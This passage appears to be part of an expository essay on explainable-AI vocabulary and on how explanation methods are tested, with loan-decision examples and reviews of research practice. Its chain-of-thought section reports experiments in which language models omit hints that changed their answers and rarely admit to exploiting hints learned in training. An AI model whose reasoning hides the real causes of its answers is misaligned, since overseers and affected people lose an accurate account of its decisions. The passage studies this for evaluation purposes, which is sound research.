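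In the second, 622 people read that a worker called Chris had been given a maintenance job or a performance rating. The story attributed the decision to a human manager or to a system with one of six names. Overall, people rated the decision as fairer when the system was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence", and they trusted it more. But the name didn't affect their answers to seven questions about whether the procedure was just. No name helped consistently, either. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for fairness and trust when the system judged Chris's performance, and the worst when it assigned the maintenance work.

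So a label can change how people judge a system they know little about, though the effect is hard to predict. "Explainable" could therefore plausibly reassure a supervisor more than it should. However, people may be more suspicious of "explainable" and "responsible" than of "algorithm", because those words make claims about quality and "algorithm" only names a technology. The participants were also members of the public who had only a few lines of text, whereas a supervisor can request documents.

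The claim about vocabulary therefore lacks direct evidence. Langer and colleagues didn't test "explainable" or "responsible", and no published experiment seems to have done so. Researchers could easily test the claim by giving compliance staff files on the lender's ensemble that are identical except for the label, which would be "explainable", "responsible" or absent. They would then record who asks for test results, a manager responsible for the system and an appeals procedure. If staff who read "explainable" asked less often than those who saw no label, the word would have contributed to weaker accountability.

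Comparing languages gives some reason to expect that mixing the terms has a modest effect on accountability. Bovens notes that French, German, Spanish, Dutch and Japanese have no exact equivalent of "accountability" and don't separate it from "responsibility" as English does. Countries that speak these languages still have courts, auditors and ombudsmen that call organisations to account. A refused applicant's protection there comes from the ombudsman's power to demand the file rather than from a distinction between the two terms.

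## Whether mixing the terms weakens the testing of explanation methods

Someone who calls a method "explainable" may mean that its explanations are true to the model, that people understand them, or that they help people do a job. A method can have any of these properties without the others. Critics of loose vocabulary argue that using one word for all three leads people to assume that a method shown to have one property has the others too. Suppose a vendor asks 40 loan clerks to rate its display of SHAP values, and 36 of them find it clear. The vendor advertises the display as explainable, and the lender's supervisor assumes that refusal letters based on it give the real reasons, although nobody has checked whether they do.

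Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, complain that the definitions and metrics of explainability have become "overloaded", which makes explainability hard to evaluate in a real system. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, say that inconsistent use of words such as "interpretability" and "transparency" makes methods harder to compare. Both papers present these problems as reasons for proposing a new classification, not as research findings.

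### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

In a *deletion test*, a researcher removes one input, runs the model again and records how much the output changes. If the explanation is faithful, removing the inputs it ranks highest should change the output most. The lender's ensemble can't run with a missing input, so the lender substitutes values from many past applicants, one at a time, and averages the resulting scores.

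The table compares the SHAP list for the refused applicant, who scored 0.35, with a rival list that also adds up to 0.35. All the figures are invented.

| Input deleted | Score without it | Change | SHAP list | Rival list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.47 | +0.12 | −0.15 | −0.05 |
| Missed payments | 0.44 | +0.09 | −0.12 | −0.22 |
| Job tenure | 0.33 | −0.02 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Deleting income changes the score most. Income also ranks first in the SHAP list, but the rival list puts missed payments far ahead. The correlation between the sizes of the listed contributions and the sizes of the score changes is 0.997 for the SHAP list and 0.36 for the rival. Three inputs are too few to prove anything, so the lender would repeat the test on several hundred applicants.

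A variant deletes the inputs one at a time, starting with the one the explanation ranks highest. In SHAP's order, the score rises from 0.35 to 0.47 after the first deletion and to 0.62, enough for the loan, once both income and missed payments are gone. The rival's order gives 0.44 and then the same 0.62. The faster the score moves, the better the ranking, and a random order serves as the baseline.

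Deletion tests have a weakness that Nauta and colleagues describe in their review of evaluation methods. Replacing the deleted values can produce applicants unlike any in the training data, such as a student with a surgeon's income, and the model may behave oddly on them. Some researchers avoid this by retraining the model without the deleted input, but then they are testing a different model. Deletion tests also favour SHAP, which calculates its values by removing inputs in much the same way.

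Another option is to run the explanation method on a model whose reasoning is known. The lender could apply SHAP to its points scorecard and check that the list matches the points. A mismatch would show a fault in the method, but a match wouldn't guarantee that SHAP also works on a model with several hundred trees.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check for saliency maps, the image heatmaps that Rudin criticises. The researcher makes a heatmap, replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and makes the heatmap again. The heatmap ought to change, because the network has lost everything it learned. With some methods it barely did, and those heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any photograph. A person who saw a neatly outlined bird could easily conclude that the network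 had recognised it. Nauta and colleagues point out that passing this check is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, since a heatmap can change and still be wrong.

One problem with these tests is that researchers use "fidelity" to mean two different things. Nauta and colleagues use it for how often an explanation and a model give the same output. By that measure, the short decision tree that agreed with the lender's ensemble on 900 of 1,000 applicants has a fidelity of 90%, even if it used different inputs to reach its answers. They warn that researchers sometimes present this figure as a test of whether the explanation follows the model's reasoning. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025) uses "fidelity" for agreement with the model's internal mechanisms, which it also calls faithfulness. A buyer who reads "90% fidelity" therefore needs to ask which of the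 two the vendor measured.

### Testing understanding and usefulness

The easiest way to test understanding is to ask people how clear an explanation is. But ratings measure people's impression of their own understanding, which may be mistaken. A stricter test is a prediction task, in which people predict the model's decisions. The researcher shows clerks some refusals with their SHAP lists, then gives them new applicants and asks what the ensemble will decide. If the clerks have learned something about the model from the lists, they should guess better than clerks who saw only the decisions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used this kind of task in their apartment experiments.

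Researchers can also estimate plausibility without recruiting anyone for a new study, by comparing an explanation with one that experts have already supplied. For a heatmap of a breast scan, Lago and colleagues use

overlap = area in both regions / area in either region

If the heatmap highlights 4 cm², the lesion covers 4 cm² and they share 2 cm², the overlap is 2/6, or about 0.33. This measures how well the heatmap matches the area an expert would look at, but not which parts of the image the network used.

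Testing whether an explanation is useful requires a task with a right answer. The lender could take 200 past loans whose outcomes it knows and ask clerks to predict which borrowers repaid. Half the clerks would see only the ensemble's score, and half would also see the SHAP list. If the clerks with the list are no more accurate and no faster, the list hasn't helped with this task, even if they find it clear.

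An explanation can also slow people down. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% longer to answer questions with a detailed diagram of an image classifier's reasoning than with an ordinary heatmap. A later version of the diagram, with interactive arrows, cut response times by 30% and raised accuracy by 30%. How designers present an explanation can therefore change how useful it is, and a deletion test would not reveal this.

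### Who has to take part in a test

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests into three levels according to who takes part:

- *Application-grounded* tests use the intended users and the real task, such as loan officers deciding on real files.
- *Human-grounded* tests use members of the public and a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.
- *Functionally grounded* tests use no people and rely on a measurement such as a deletion score or the length of a rule list.

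Tests without people are cheap, and they suit methods that are not ready to try on users. Doshi-Velez and Kim think they work best once experiments with people have shown that the kind of model being tested is interpretable. Otherwise, a researcher may spend years shortening rule lists without knowing whether shorter lists help anyone.

People are poor judges of faithfulness, so the levels shouldn't be read as a ranking from weak evidence to strong. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a heatmap that a person can only inspect by eye. If it highlights something strange, either the model has gone wrong and the heatmap accurately shows the error, or the model is sound and the heatmap is false. If it looks sensible, the model and the heatmap may both be right, or a misleading heatmap may be hiding a flawed model. Nauta and colleagues also report the objection that user studies favour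 simple explanations close to what people already expect.

Experiments with people are the best evidence of understanding and usefulness, but faithfulness has to be tested on the model. A lender that wants to claim all three therefore has to run at least two kinds of test.

### What researchers test in practice

Nauta and colleagues examined how 312 papers tested the explanation methods they introduced. Of these papers, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that looked reasonable. Overall, 58% tested their methods quantitatively and 22% ran a study with people. Of those studies, 23% involved experts in the method's intended field, so only about 5% of all the papers had an application-grounded test.

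Seventy-three of the papers measured exactly one property of their explanations, often what Nauta and colleagues call *coherence*. Coherence is agreement with what people already know or believe, so it is close to plausibility. These papers come closest to the practice that critics of the vocabulary describe, which is treating a plausible explanation as a faithful one. But the review recorded what the papers tested, not what they claimed, so it can't show how many did this.

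For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025), Suh, Hurley and colleagues searched Scopus and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of these and discarded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237 papers, 128 (54%) had tested a method with people, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

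This figure is best treated as a minimum. Suh and colleagues could find a study with people only if it was mentioned in the paper's title or abstract, and their search terms didn't include "user study" or "participants". Their total may also include many papers that apply an existing method instead of introducing one. Nauta and colleagues read the papers and found 22%, about thirty times as much, although they covered only leading conferences. Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise their result only to 7%. The true share is probably between the two figures, both of which are low.

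The 54% is more informative because these papers used terms for human testing, yet 109 of them did none. Some of the other papers' tests were weak. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many just asked people whether the method was explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

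Suh and colleagues call human testing the gold standard for claims of explainability. Their scoring gives a 0 to a paper with an excellent deletion test but no participants, and a 1 to a paper that asked ten students for their opinion. That is reasonable for claims about understanding. But a reader who took "validated explainability" to include faithfulness would be confusing the two, which is the mistake that critics of the vocabulary fear.

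### Reasoning text from language models

The main current case is *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) compares it to showing one's working. If the lender used a language model, the text might read, "Income is low and there are two missed payments, so the risk is too high." Most people would find this easier to understand than a SHAP list, but that doesn't mean it accurately describes how the model reached its decision.

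Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, estimated how often researchers treat such text as a way to make a system interpretable. They collected 1,000 recent papers with chain of thought in the abstract and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, sort them. In 24.4% of the papers, researchers used chain of thought in a system or dataset and presented it as a source of interpretability. In another 3.4%, they described the technique as interpretable but did not build on it in this way. The two groups together made up 38% of the papers on medical AI (16 of 42) and 63% of those on autonomous vehicles (17 of 27).

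Barez and colleagues checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 83%, so the estimate is rough. Their instructions to GPT-4o also began with the claim that chain of thought is not interpretable, which may have influenced the sorting. More importantly, they treated "interpretable", "explainable" and "transparent" as equivalent in the instructions, so the count can't show whether one of these words leads to more overclaiming than another. Some authors may also have meant only that people can read the text, which is true.

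The usual way to test whether the text is faithful is to plant a hint. Suppose the lender's model approves an application. The lender adds a note to the same file saying that the branch manager expects a refusal, and the model now refuses. If the reasoning mentions only income and missed payments, it has left out what changed the decision. Researchers repeat this many times and calculate

acknowledgement rate = cases where the text admits the hint's influence / cases where the hint changed the answer

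In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a similar test on twelve open-weight models, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did. Models were least likely to acknowledge hints that appealed to consistency, doing so in 35.5% of cases. The results don't cover models released after early 2026.

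Young also searched for keywords acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests the models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, a refused applicant who saw only the answer would usually not learn about the manager's note.

*Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compares three ways of judging whether a text acknowledges a hint. The three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. The model Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when judged by a keyword search and a panel of language models, but seventh when judged by Claude Sonnet 4. A shared definition of "faithful" was therefore not enough to make the results comparable.

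Zaman and Srivastava object to the hint test in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), arguing that a short text can't mention everything that influenced an answer, so a text that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They gave hints to three small models, then applied two other tests to the reasoning texts that didn't mention the hints. The table adds a fourth test, from *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which uses no hints.

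| Test | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hint | Faithful if the text mentions the hint that changed the answer | At most 20% faithful for the three small models |
| Filler | Faithful if replacing the text with three dots changes the answer | Over 20% faithful in many settings, and 60% in one, among texts that failed the hint test |
| Unlearning | Faithful if making the model forget one reasoning step changes its answer | At least half faithful for one model, among texts that failed the hint test and that this method could assess |
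| Paired questions | Unfaithful if the model argues for "yes" both to "Is X bigger than Y?" and to "Is Y bigger than X?", or for "no" to both | 0.04% unfaithful for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning |

Researchers using the word "faithful" found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed in 75% of cases on a hint test and 0.04% on a test with paired questions. Both results can be true because the hint test counts only cases in which the researchers had already changed the model's answer, whereas the paired questions are used to check for contradictions that arise without interference.

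Part of the dispute is about the meaning of "faithful". Barez and colleagues call a reasoning text faithful only if the reasoning is sound, the answer depends on it and the text includes all the relevant causes. Zaman and Srivastava treat the last requirement as a separate property, completeness. To support this, they sampled many reasoning texts for each question. When a hint was attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance that at least one of sixteen texts mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Extra samples made little difference when hints were hidden in formatting or metadata. This is fair evidence that some omissions come from brevity, but an applicant gets only one explanation. If it omits the manager's note, calling it incomplete rather than unfaithful doesn't help the applicant contest the refusal.

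As Young notes, a chain of thought that isn't fully faithful to the model's internal computation might still help a developer notice dangerous behaviour. But in Anthropic's experiments, models learned during training to exploit hints and mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time, so a developer relying on the text alone would have missed most of the exploitation.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) points out that these tests usually evaluate a model or a whole response rather than what each step contributes. It compares how important the steps appear with how important they are. It also cites evidence that models often keep generating text after their answer is fixed, in which case the later steps may be easy to follow but irrelevant to the result.

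### Other reasons for weak testing

Researchers could test explanation methods badly even if they used every term precisely. Experiments with loan officers or radiologists cost money and take months. Authors may also have little reason to run them, since the papers with only anecdotal evidence in Nauta and colleagues' review had all appeared at leading conferences. Faithfulness is also hard to test because, as Bordt and colleagues pointed out, there is no correct explanation to compare with. Reasoning text in ordinary language is readable but can't be checked mechanically, so researchers rarely test its validity directly, as *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) observes.

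Reviewers can treat the terms as synonyms and still distinguish the properties being tested. Nauta and colleagues equated "explainability" and "interpretability", but they list correctness and coherence as separate properties and warn against confusing them. They also found that the share of papers with quantitative tests grew slightly over the years they studied, while the share with only anecdotes fell. Testing therefore improved even though researchers had not agreed on the terms, although clearer terms might have made it improve faster.

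Separating the terms can even give researchers an excuse not to test their models' explanations. Some papers in both reviews presented a model as interpretable or explainable by design and concluded that it needed no test. Rudin's distinction could encourage this, because it treats an interpretable model as its own explanation. Such an explanation is faithful, since the clerk sees the calculation the lender used, but that doesn't show that the clerk understands a four-hundred-line scorecard or makes better decisions with it.

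Recent frameworks focus on naming the properties of explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications and sorted the measurements in them into 41 groups. Their framework, VXAI, classifies each group by the kind of explanation it suits, the context the test needs and which of seven qualities it measures. These qualities include fidelity, plausibility and parsimony (conciseness). A lender could use VXAI to find a faithfulness test that suits SHAP lists. VXAI covers only tests without people, so the lender would have to look elsewhere for a test of whether explanations help clerks make better decisions.

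Lago and colleagues, who work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), propose four tests for explanations in medical devices:

1. *Consistency*: similar images get similar explanations.
2. *Plausibility*: the explanation matches what experts would point to.
3. *Fidelity*: the explanation reflects how the model works.
4. *Usefulness*: medical professionals perform better or faster with it.

Lago and colleagues tried the first three on two heatmap methods, Ablation CAM and Eigen CAM, using 150 synthetic breast scans, half of which contained a lesion. The heatmaps changed noticeably when they altered the radiation dose or rotated the image, although the model's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM did better than Eigen CAM on both plausibility and fidelity. They didn't test usefulness, which requires medical professionals, and they didn't set passing scores.

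The order of the tests is debatable. Lago and colleagues put plausibility before fidelity so that experts don't waste time on poor explanations. But they also describe a flawed model that recognises sick patients from information in the background of the image. A faithful heatmap would highlight the background, so it would fail the plausibility test and might never reach the fidelity test, even though a developer needs to see it. Testing fidelity first would avoid this problem with little extra work, since neither test needs new participants.

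Lago and colleagues are no more consistent in their terms than other researchers. They use "interpretability" both for a model that is explainable by design and for how well a radiologist can understand an explanation. Their tests are still distinct because each has its own definition and measurements.

### Separating vocabulary from the other causes

Nobody seems to have tested whether vocabulary affects how researchers evaluate explanations. A conference could do so by randomly assigning authors to one of three submission forms a few months before the deadline. The first group would answer a single question about how they tested their method's explainability. The second would answer separate questions about faithfulness, understanding and usefulness. The second group might run more kinds of test just because the longer form reminded them to, so the third group would get the single question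 with an instruction to test explainability in three ways, described without the separate names. Only a difference between the second and third groups would show that the names themselves mattered.

The conference could measure the other causes by offering half of each group free participants for a user study and giving some authors a model whose reasoning is known. If free participants led to many more user studies but the wording of the form made no difference, cost would be the better explanation.

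The experiment should also measure how readers interpret the results. Researchers could give reviewers one of two versions of a paper that reports a successful deletion test but no study with human participants. The versions would differ only in whether they call the method "explainable" or "faithful". Reviewers would then say whether the paper had shown that people understand the explanations. If more of those who read the "explainable" version said yes, the word would have led some reviewers to believe the paper had shown something it did not test.

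An easier study could start from the 312 papers whose classifications Nauta and colleagues have published online. Researchers would record what each paper claims and whether it defines its terms, then compare papers from the same conference and year that introduce similar methods. If the papers that define their terms make fewer untested claims, that would be weak support for the argument that mixing the terms weakens testing, because careful authors may be more likely both to define their terms and to test their methods.
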